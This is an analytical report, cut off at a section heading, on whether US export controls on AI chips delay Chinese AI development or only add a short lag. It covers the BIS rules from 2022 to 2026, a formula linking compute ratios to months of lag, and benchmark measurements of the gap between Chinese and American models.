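# When compute restrictions delay rivals and when they merely add latency

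## What do compute controls restrict, and when does a lag count as a delay?

Compute controls are export rules that limit another country's access to compute, the computing power behind modern artificial intelligence. They restrict advanced chips, the machines that make those chips and the renting of chips in data centres abroad. Engineers count compute in chips or in single arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. An earlier case is CoCom, the committee through which the US and its allies restricted exports to communist states during the Cold War.

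Compute controls are based on the idea that a country with fewer chips will build weaker AI systems, or build the same ones later. A rival may reach everything the leader reaches, but a few months later each time. Or it may fall further behind each year, until the leader has abilities that the rival cannot match or counter. People who disagree about which of these outcomes the American controls have produced often have different hardware, rules or goals in mind, so this section covers those first.

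### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them by the parameters in large grids (matrices). An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images on a screen, does thousands. That is why GPUs became the main chips used for AI. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, has since added circuits designed specifically to multiply matrices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first generation, from 2017, in which each circuit multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock.

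A chip's peak throughput is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) at 16-bit precision, meaning each number takes up sixteen binary digits. Analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak throughput. One H100 running at its peak would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand of them running at 40% of their peak would need about a month.

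High arithmetic throughput is of little use if the chip's memory supplies data too slowly. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, and a chip with the H100's throughput can read 3,500 gigabytes a second from its memory. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read every parameter once, which takes 40 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per parameter, takes 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Operators recover much of this lost capacity by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

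This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor, and why memory has become the tighter constraint. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit throughput of Nvidia's best datacentre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double.

The speed of the links between chips also matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Thousands of chips divide the work and exchange results at every step, and they sit idle if the links are slow.

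How much each of these matters depends on whether a developer is training a model or running it. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data, measures its errors, adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats this for weeks or months. This requires high throughput and fast links, usually in one closely connected cluster. Running the finished model, called inference, involves many small requests that an operator can spread over many sites, and memory tends to be the limit. A country with too few chips for training may not get the model at all. If it is short only of chips for inference, it has the model but can offer it to fewer users or give it less time on each task.

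### Three points of control

Toolmakers build the equipment for making AI chips, a factory uses it to print circuits on silicon, another plant joins each processor to its memory, and a data-centre operator installs the finished chips and either uses them or rents them out. A government can intervene at more than one of these stages, and how soon the effects appear depends on the stage.

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit what a rival's own factories can make in later years, but not the chips it can buy this year. Controls on finished chips reduce new supply within months, though chips already in the country keep running. Controls on remote access restrict renting chips located elsewhere. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia imports no chips, so a rule about shipments to China does not apply to it.

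The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, covered the first two together in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule also extends to factories outside America. Under its "foreign direct product" provisions, a chip made abroad with certain American technology or software needs a US licence if it is going to China. Without these provisions, the controls would have missed most of the chips they were aimed at, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's leading chips. The US needed other governments' help to control equipment, and the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* names the Netherlands and Japan as the allies that joined. HBM has its own entry on the American control list, which makes it a fourth, smaller point of control, since a rival's processor still needs memory next to it.

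The controls fall short of an embargo. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists parts of the supply chain still open to China: some advanced chips under licence, some equipment, older manufacturing technology, materials, open-source research and the training of Chinese staff. It also listed third-party computing, a gap that the bureau set out to narrow in November 2026.

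### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

The thresholds use a measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. This puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In the bureau's example, a chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. An H100 scores about 15,800.

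In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure, performance density, which divides a chip's score by its area. The bureau explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it wanted to head off future workarounds. Without the measure, a buyer could assemble many small, efficient chips that each scored below the limit. The full thresholds are in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It followed these with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The threshold given here for remote access is from a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

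| In force | Change | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–21 October 2022, in stages | Licence for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, with a presumption of denial | Chips: score of 4,800 or more *and* links of 600 gigabytes a second or more | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 November 2023 (announced 17 October) | No more link test; new density test | 4,800 or more; *or* 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more. Lower band, open to export after notice to the bureau: 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
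| April 2025 | Licence for Nvidia's H20 | The H20's memory speed or link speed | Nvidia's disclosure |
| July 2025 | Government promises licences for the H20 | None | Nvidia's announcement |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Score below 21,000; memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second; shipments to China no more than 50% of US shipments of the same product | Bureau of Industry and Security |
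| 19 November 2026 | Licence for data centres that rent significant compute to companies with headquarters in China | Combined score above 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s | Morrison Foerster |

The H20 entries rely on Nvidia's statements because the government notified the company directly and published no rule. President Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Nvidia was to pay the US government in exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The table omits the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, because it never had any effect. The Trump administration disowned it that May and formally rescinded it in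 November 2026.

The thresholds changed partly because Nvidia designed chips to avoid them. The 2022 test restricted only chips with both high throughput and fast links, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which kept the throughput but had slower links. The 2023 test restricted those chips too. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had throughput low enough to avoid the restrictions and plenty of fast memory, making it good for running models but poor for training them. That is why the 2025 restriction included memory speed, which neither earlier chip test had covered.

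The January 2026 change loosened the controls. Its ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the score that triggered a near-automatic refusal in 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures compare the peak performance of single chips. An H200 still needs a licence, and the growth in China's total computing power depends on how many licences the US government grants and how many chips Chinese firms buy.

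### What the controls are for

Officials have given more than one account of what the controls are meant to restrict. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote mostly about denying particular uses: the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, radar and jamming, faster military planning, and mass surveillance. A year later Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said in the bureau's announcement that the updated rules kept a "clear focus on military applications".

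By January 2026 the emphasis had shifted to keeping a lead over China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the H200 policy was needed to maintain American "technological superiority", and that the conditions on sales were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. The 50% cap fits that goal, but it would make little sense as a way to keep chips from a weapons laboratory, which might need only a few hundred. The November 2026 rule has a third aim, between the other two. The bureau wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models at all, because it argues that such models can support military and intelligence work.

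Whether compute controls work depends on their aim. If China's best models trail America's by eight months indefinitely, the US has kept its lead, but controls meant to keep a certain capability from the Chinese military have failed after delaying it by eight months. People who say the controls "work" or "don't work" are assuming one of these aims, often without saying which.

### Latency and delay

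The capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a given level of capability and the rival reaching it. *Latency* here means a short and roughly constant lag. *Delay* means a lag that keeps growing, or one that lasts long enough to change what either side can do.

Take two invented rivals. The leader reaches a new level of capability every January.

| | Leader | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
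| Level 1 | January 2027 | September 2027 (8 months) | September 2027 (8 months) |
| Level 2 | January 2028 | September 2028 (8 months) | May 2029 (16 months) |
| Level 3 | January 2029 | September 2029 (8 months) | January 2031 (24 months) |

Rival A suffers latency, because it started later but moves as fast as the leader. Rival B suffers delay, because it needs 20 months for a step that takes the leader 12. It therefore moves at 60% of the leader's speed and falls another eight months behind with every level. Nobody could tell the two rivals apart from their results in September 2027, but a year later A reaches the second level and B does not. A single measurement of the lag, however careful, therefore cannot show whether a country is in A's position or B's. The lag alone also doesn't show how much the controls contributed. If Rival A would have trailed by five months with all the chips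 it wanted, the controls account for three of the eight months.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas expects China to look like A at first and like B later. Harithas projected that the US would have about 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but argued that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory. China could probably already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 GPUs. If a single model needs millions of chips by 2030, a mix of smuggled, modified and domestically made chips will no longer be enough. The forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow at that pace, and Harithas also thinks China may find methods that need far less compute.

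Under the second half of the definition, a lag can count as a delay even if it never grows. Suppose the leader builds a model that finds security holes in software better than any human, and the rival takes eight months to match it. If the leader's banks and power companies can find and repair their own holes in six months, the rival's model arrives too late to do much damage, so a constant lag has changed the outcome. If the repairs take two years, because the holes are in old industrial equipment that is hard to update, most of them will be unfinished when the rival catches up. Whether a constant lag counts as a delay therefore depends on how long the leader needs to make use of it, which will differ from one capability to the next.

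The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. If the leader's systems double in some measure of performance every twelve months, a rival eight months behind faces systems 1.6 times as good as its own. If the leader uses its models for AI research and the doubling time falls to four months, a rival still eight months behind faces systems four times as good as its own.

The value of a delay depends on what one expects from the technology. CSIS's paper describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will dominate for a century. If they are right, even a few weeks could be decisive. The same paper compares AI to nuclear deterrence, where the second country to arrive does not need parity. If that comparison is right, the leader gains very little from the eight months unless it uses them.

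## How does a shortage of chips become months of lag?

How many months a rival lags depends on the ratio of its computing power to the leader's and on how fast computing power grows. For example, if everyone's computing power doubled every six months, a rival with half the leader's chips would have the computing power the leader had six months earlier, and a rival with a quarter would be a year behind.

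### From a ratio to a number of months

Let k be the compute ratio, so that with k = 10 the leader has ten times the rival's compute. Suppose that each side's physical compute grows c-fold a year, and that both use the same algorithms, whose efficiency grows a-fold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so on both sides it grows by a factor of c × a each year. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown k-fold. If that takes t years, then

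(c × a)^t = k

and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the lag:

t = ln k / (ln c + ln a)

With round numbers of c = 4 and a = 3, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so a rival with a twelfth of the leader's compute is one year behind. A rival with a tenth is about 11 months behind.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio k, each doubling of k adds the same lag, only about 3.3 months. Raising k from 6 to 12 adds as much time as raising it from 50 to 100. A government that has already held a rival to a sixth of its own compute must cut the rival to a twelfth to gain about 3.3 more months.

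How fast compute is growing depends on what one counts. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. The capacity of the largest single data centre has grown at a rate between these two, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table uses a = 3 throughout.

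| What is growing | c | Lag when k = 10 | Added lag when k doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers used above | 4 | 11.1 months | 3.3 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 10.2 months | 3.1 months |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 | 12.1 months | 3.6 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 13.7 months | 4.1 months |

Training compute is the natural measure for a lag between the best models on each side. Spending at the leading companies supports an estimate of about fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more performance each year, so if the companies' costs fell at that rate, Anthropic's compute grew about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold.

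Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, though. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories' compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it, and that within a few years its growth may depend on how many chips the industry makes. If c fell from 5 to 2.5 for both sides, the lag from a tenfold ratio would rise from about 10 months to nearly 14, even if no government changed its rules.

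Estimates of *a* vary widely, but the lag is not very sensitive to *a*. With *c* = 5 and *k* = 10, the lag is 12 months if *a* = 2 and about 8 months if *a* = 6.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives a lag in that range, 17 months at c = 5, if the rival must match the leader's physical compute without help from better algorithms. But the essay also argues that most advances pass quickly between the two countries. If so, the lag should be near or below the bottom of that range.

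### A smaller stock or slower growth

So far both sides have grown at the same rate, which keeps the lag constant. Now let the leader's compute grow c_L-fold a year and the rival's c_R-fold. The ratio k grows by a factor of c_L / c_R every year, and the lag rises each year by

ln(c_L / c_R) / ln(c_L × a)

A one-off cut in the rival's stock of compute produces latency. Halving the stock, for example, lengthens the lag by 3.3 months once. A lasting cut in the rival's growth rate produces delay, because the lag keeps lengthening. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the rival's threefold, with a = 3, the lag lengthens by about 1.4 months every year, which adds up to more than the effect of the halving after about two and a half years.

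This formula measures the lag as the time since the leader was at the rival's present level. The lag can also be measured as the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. They are equal when both sides move at the same speed, but the forward-looking gap is longer when the rival is slower. The invented Rival B, for example, took 20 months to cover each year of the leader's progress. It therefore lost eight months for each of those years, but its backward-looking lag grew by only 4.8 months per calendar year. With c_L = 4 and a = 3, a chip shortage alone would slow a rival that much if it held the growth of the rival's compute to about 1.5-fold a year.

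A rival whose compute stopped growing would still improve, because it would keep getting better algorithms. With the same numbers, it would progress at 44% of the leader's speed and fall another 6.7 months behind each year. A hardware freeze can't do more than that if algorithms spread freely. To make the rival fall behind faster, the leader would have to reduce the rival's existing compute or keep the algorithms from it.

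A rule's text does not always make clear whether the rule affects the stock of chips or its growth rate. If a ban on finished chips still leaves the rival a steady tenth of what the leader adds, the ratio settles at ten and the lag stops growing. If the rival gets a fixed number of chips each year while the leader's purchases multiply, the ratio keeps rising. The cap on H200 sales to China is 50% of American shipments, so China's supply of that chip can grow as long as America's does.

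Astral Codex Ten cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that show how much enforcement can matter. They start from an American stock of compute about ten times China's. In 2026, the US would add 31 times as much new compute as China without chip smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Suppose the American stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's computing capacity did in Epoch AI's most recent count. Without smuggling, the ratio rises from 10 to about 17, and at the same growth rate the lag goes from 13.5 months to 16.6. With smuggling, neither changes. The projections predate the decision to allow H200 sales, but the arithmetic still shows that the same written rule leads to delay without smuggling and to latency with it.

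Renting can also keep a rival's compute growing quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the South China Morning Post, projects that China's rented foreign compute will grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would be about as fast as the world's total compute is growing. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets this kind of renting, so it could slow the growth of China's compute as well as reduce the amount it has.

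### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that equal effective compute gives equal capability on both sides, though capability need not rise in proportion to compute. Distillation breaks that assumption in the rival's favour, because a rival that trains a model on the leader's outputs gains abilities it did not have to discover itself. Differences in hardware can work against the rival. Epoch AI estimates that while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, which newer chips largely explain. A rival stuck with older chips would therefore fall further behind in running agents than a count in H100-equivalents would show.

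The assumption that algorithms spread at once is weaker. If each improvement reaches the rival d years late, the lag becomes (ln k + d ln a) / (ln c + ln a). With c = 5 and a = 3, six months of secrecy adds about 2.4 months to the lag. The leading companies try to keep secrets. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's aim as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

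*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing the research. If everyone's effective compute began to grow twice as fast, the lag from a tenfold ratio would halve, from about 10 months to 5. If only the leader sped up, the rival would move at half the leader's speed and fall behind by another six months each year, or by about three months at the low end of METR's range and eight at the high end.

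So the same acceleration could shrink the lag or turn latency into delay, depending on whether the rival also speeds up. METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with Chinese laboratories, which also use AI for research but have fewer chips to run it on. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees whose number depends on available compute, and lists AI research among the jobs to which a country with more compute can assign more of them.

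A published method may also be of little use to a developer with too few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, with some methods working only in very large training runs. Davidson is discussing whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute, but the point also applies to a rival. In the extreme case, where every improvement needs the leader's scale, the rival must wait until it has the same physical compute, which takes the 17 months given above instead of 10. METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, which Davidson counts as evidence against strong dependence on scale.

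National totals are also a poor guide to the compute behind any one model. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China owns less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. A ratio of 20 would mean a lag of about 13 months at c = 5. King adds that renting American capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%, which would shorten the lag by about two months according to the formula.

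But neither country puts all its compute into one model. RAND notes that even American companies spend only a fraction of theirs on training their leading models, and it compares a shortage of compute to a factory with fewer production lines, which can still make its flagship product but not many other things. Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 2% of its national compute and the rival's uses 8%. The leader's run is then 5 times the size of the rival's, not 20 times, and the lag is about 7 months. A rival can also hide slower growth for a time by quadrupling the share of compute that goes to its best model, which gains it about six months. It cannot keep raising that share indefinitely, and each increase leaves less compute for experiments and users.

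If training has to happen in one place, the size of a country's largest site also limits how much compute it can concentrate on one model. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, yet *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. That is a ratio of about 14, which corresponds to a lag of nearly 12 months. The gap between national compute totals therefore sometimes overstates the gap between models and sometimes roughly matches it, depending on how each side organises its training.

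### The time between a rule and its effect

The formula treats a change in compute as if it affected the next model at once, but a buyer with a stockpile can carry on as before. Suppose a rule stops a rival's chip imports in January 2027, when the rival has a year's supply in its warehouses. The rival installs those chips on schedule through 2027. The shortage first affects a training run that starts in the spring of 2028, and the public sees the resulting model that autumn, after several months of training and testing. The rival's 2027 models would therefore show no effect from the rule.

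Something like this has happened more than once. RAND credits the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until November 2023, with enabling the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Three years after the first rule, Astral Codex Ten still described China's best-known models as trained mainly on stockpiled and smuggled American chips. News of the December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory leaked that July, and according to RAND, Chinese firms then stockpiled enough to cover their needs for the next few years.

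Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to affect a rival's models, and controls on rented compute should affect them fastest. A company cannot stockpile rented computing time, so it loses access when the rule takes effect, except under existing contracts and exemptions.

For the same reason, the lags analysts measured in 2026 are weak evidence of the latest restrictions' effect. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). No developer has yet had time to train and release a leading model under those conditions.

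Even a real change in the lag may take years to stand out from measurement error. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of July 2026, scored 157.3, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. That interval spans five points, which is more than four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A lag growing by 1.4 months a year would take about three years to grow that much.

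### The same lag with a wider gap

The faster the leader improves, the wider the gap in ability a given lag leaves, and the leader's pace has risen. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. An eight-month lag therefore left a rival about 4 points behind at the old rate and leaves it about 9 points behind at the new one. Nine points is slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.4 Pro of March 2026.

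Under the formula, the trend can speed up for more than one reason. If effective compute starts growing faster for everyone, the same compute ratio produces a shorter lag, and the gap in points need not change. If each tenfold increase in effective compute instead starts to bring a larger gain in ability, the lag stays the same and the gap widens. A lag that stays constant through an acceleration could therefore mean that each increase in compute now brings a larger gain, or that the rival has fallen further behind in effective compute. Epoch AI cautions that it documented the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers, and that other work may not have sped up as much.

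On some measures the gap grows even if the trend doesn't change. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent usually finishes much faster than the human.

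From 2019 to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. A leader eight months ahead has 2.2 times its rival's time horizon at the older rate and 4.7 times at the newer one.

Suppose the leader's horizon is 27 hours, the highest that METR has reported for a public model. A rival eight months behind is at about 6 hours. If both continue at the same rate for a year, the leader reaches 272 hours, almost seven working weeks, and the rival reaches 58 hours, or about a week and a half. The lag is still eight months and the leader's horizon is still 4.7 times the rival's, but the difference has grown from 21 hours to 214. That difference matters for some jobs, such as an important project that needs a month of unbroken work, which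 only the leader could hand to an AI.

The ratio between time horizons is more reliable than the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes how METR estimates human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although one kind of systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new measurements are equally robust, the ratio for an eight-month lag is between about 4 and 5.5. However, equal ratios do not always mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The irregularity is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the horizons of current models.

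The gap between leader and rival may be smaller in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If this shortfall affected leader and rival equally, the ratio between their horizons would not change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October, and when growth is slower, the same lag in months means a smaller ratio. If everyday work follows that slower trend, a rival eight months behind is much closer to the leader there than on METR's tasks.

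## How far behind are Chinese models, and is the chip shortage the reason?

Most estimates from late 2025 to mid-2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Others range from a few weeks to nearly a year, depending on which tests the analyst chose and whether the analyst counted models that American companies have not released. The cause of the lag is harder to determine than its size, because many of the Chinese developers that lack chips also lack money.

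### The main measurements

From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Some of that spread comes from timing. Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025 scored 145.3, slightly more than Google's best model of March 2025 (144.0) and slightly less than OpenAI's o3 of April (146.8), so China was about four months behind. The autumn models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored no better, so by mid-December the lag had doubled to about eight months. The lag grows by a month every month until the next strong Chinese release and then drops, so an estimate made just after a release understates the usual lag.

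Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them, with the closed models at the frontier. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trailed by an average of four months and 8 index points. The four-month estimate is probably low, because 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, also scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which puts it at least five months behind.

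In May, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind and performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. These results don't prove that the lag shrank by two months, because only V4 Pro's included a test of abstract reasoning, on which it did badly.

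The UK AI Security Institute found a similar lag on 70 tests of specific hacking skills. It estimates that recent open-weight models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The estimate covers only hacking, and the lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks than on short tasks.

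Stanford's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict all of this, but the small gap it reports is compatible with a lag of several months. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the index described the gap as "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. That figure is a percentage of a score on a public leaderboard, which can't be read as a length of time. Suppose the leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and the leader has 1,500 points. On the usual scale, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the same 56% for votes between GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 mini. Those two models are four to six points apart on Epoch AI's index, or four to five months of progress.

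### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI adapts item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. A simple average would count an easy question as much as a hard one. Item response theory instead looks at which models solved which tasks, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

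p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then e^(θ − δ). The task's difficulty cancels out in the ratio of two models' odds, so the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

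To calculate the lag, CAISI plots these scores against release dates, fits one line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and measures how far apart the lines are in time.

The method reduces ability to one number and assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Epoch AI's index relaxes the second assumption by also estimating how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. The result also depends on CAISI's weighting, which counts hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but it was far behind on the only hacking test and the only abstract reasoning test it took. Each of those two weak results therefore counted as much as the three strong mathematics results combined.

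CAISI also belongs to the department that writes the chip rules, so a sceptic might suspect it of choosing unflattering tests. To guard against this, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, to rule out a faulty setup. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. Outsiders still can't check the results on its unpublished tests.

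### Why public and unpublished tests disagree

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, using different tests, found a gap of eight months. The table shows some of CAISI's results, with the last column calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Test | Task | Public? | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4 Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
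| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level and research science | Yes | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No, though a few outside parties may have seen them | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
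| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |

Part of the contrast comes from a ceiling effect. On GPQA-Diamond the models are only 6 percentage points apart, but GPT-5.5 gets 4% of the questions wrong and V4 Pro gets 10% wrong. On PortBench they are 34 points apart. Measured in odds, the gap on PortBench is less than twice the gap on GPQA-Diamond, which is still a real difference but a much smaller one than the percentages suggest. (None of the ratios reaches the factor of 14, because each test mixes tasks of very different difficulty, which dilutes the difference in the averages.)

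Another possible cause is contamination, since questions from public tests circulate online with their answers and a model may have seen them in training. Developers can also tune a model towards a well-known test without showing it the questions. Epoch AI suspects that models trained on a stronger model's outputs are especially prone to this and do worse on anything outside the usual benchmarks.

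Contamination can't explain everything, though, because V4 Pro's largest deficit was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public (CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks). Chinese models also fall behind on short tasks, not only on long, multi-step ones. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which involves many steps, but fell well short on the much shorter ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. DeepSeek's report left out the three tests with the largest gaps. DeepSeek may have picked the tests on which its model looked best, or it may have focused its work on the tests it planned to report. CAISI's data fit either explanation.

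The same pattern appeared before V4 Pro. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but only 40% on hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The pattern appeared again in GLM-5.2. Z.ai rated the model's coding between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both from spring 2026, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro and well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6. The unpublished tests are a better guide to how a model will handle problems its developer did not prepare for.

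### Models the public cannot use

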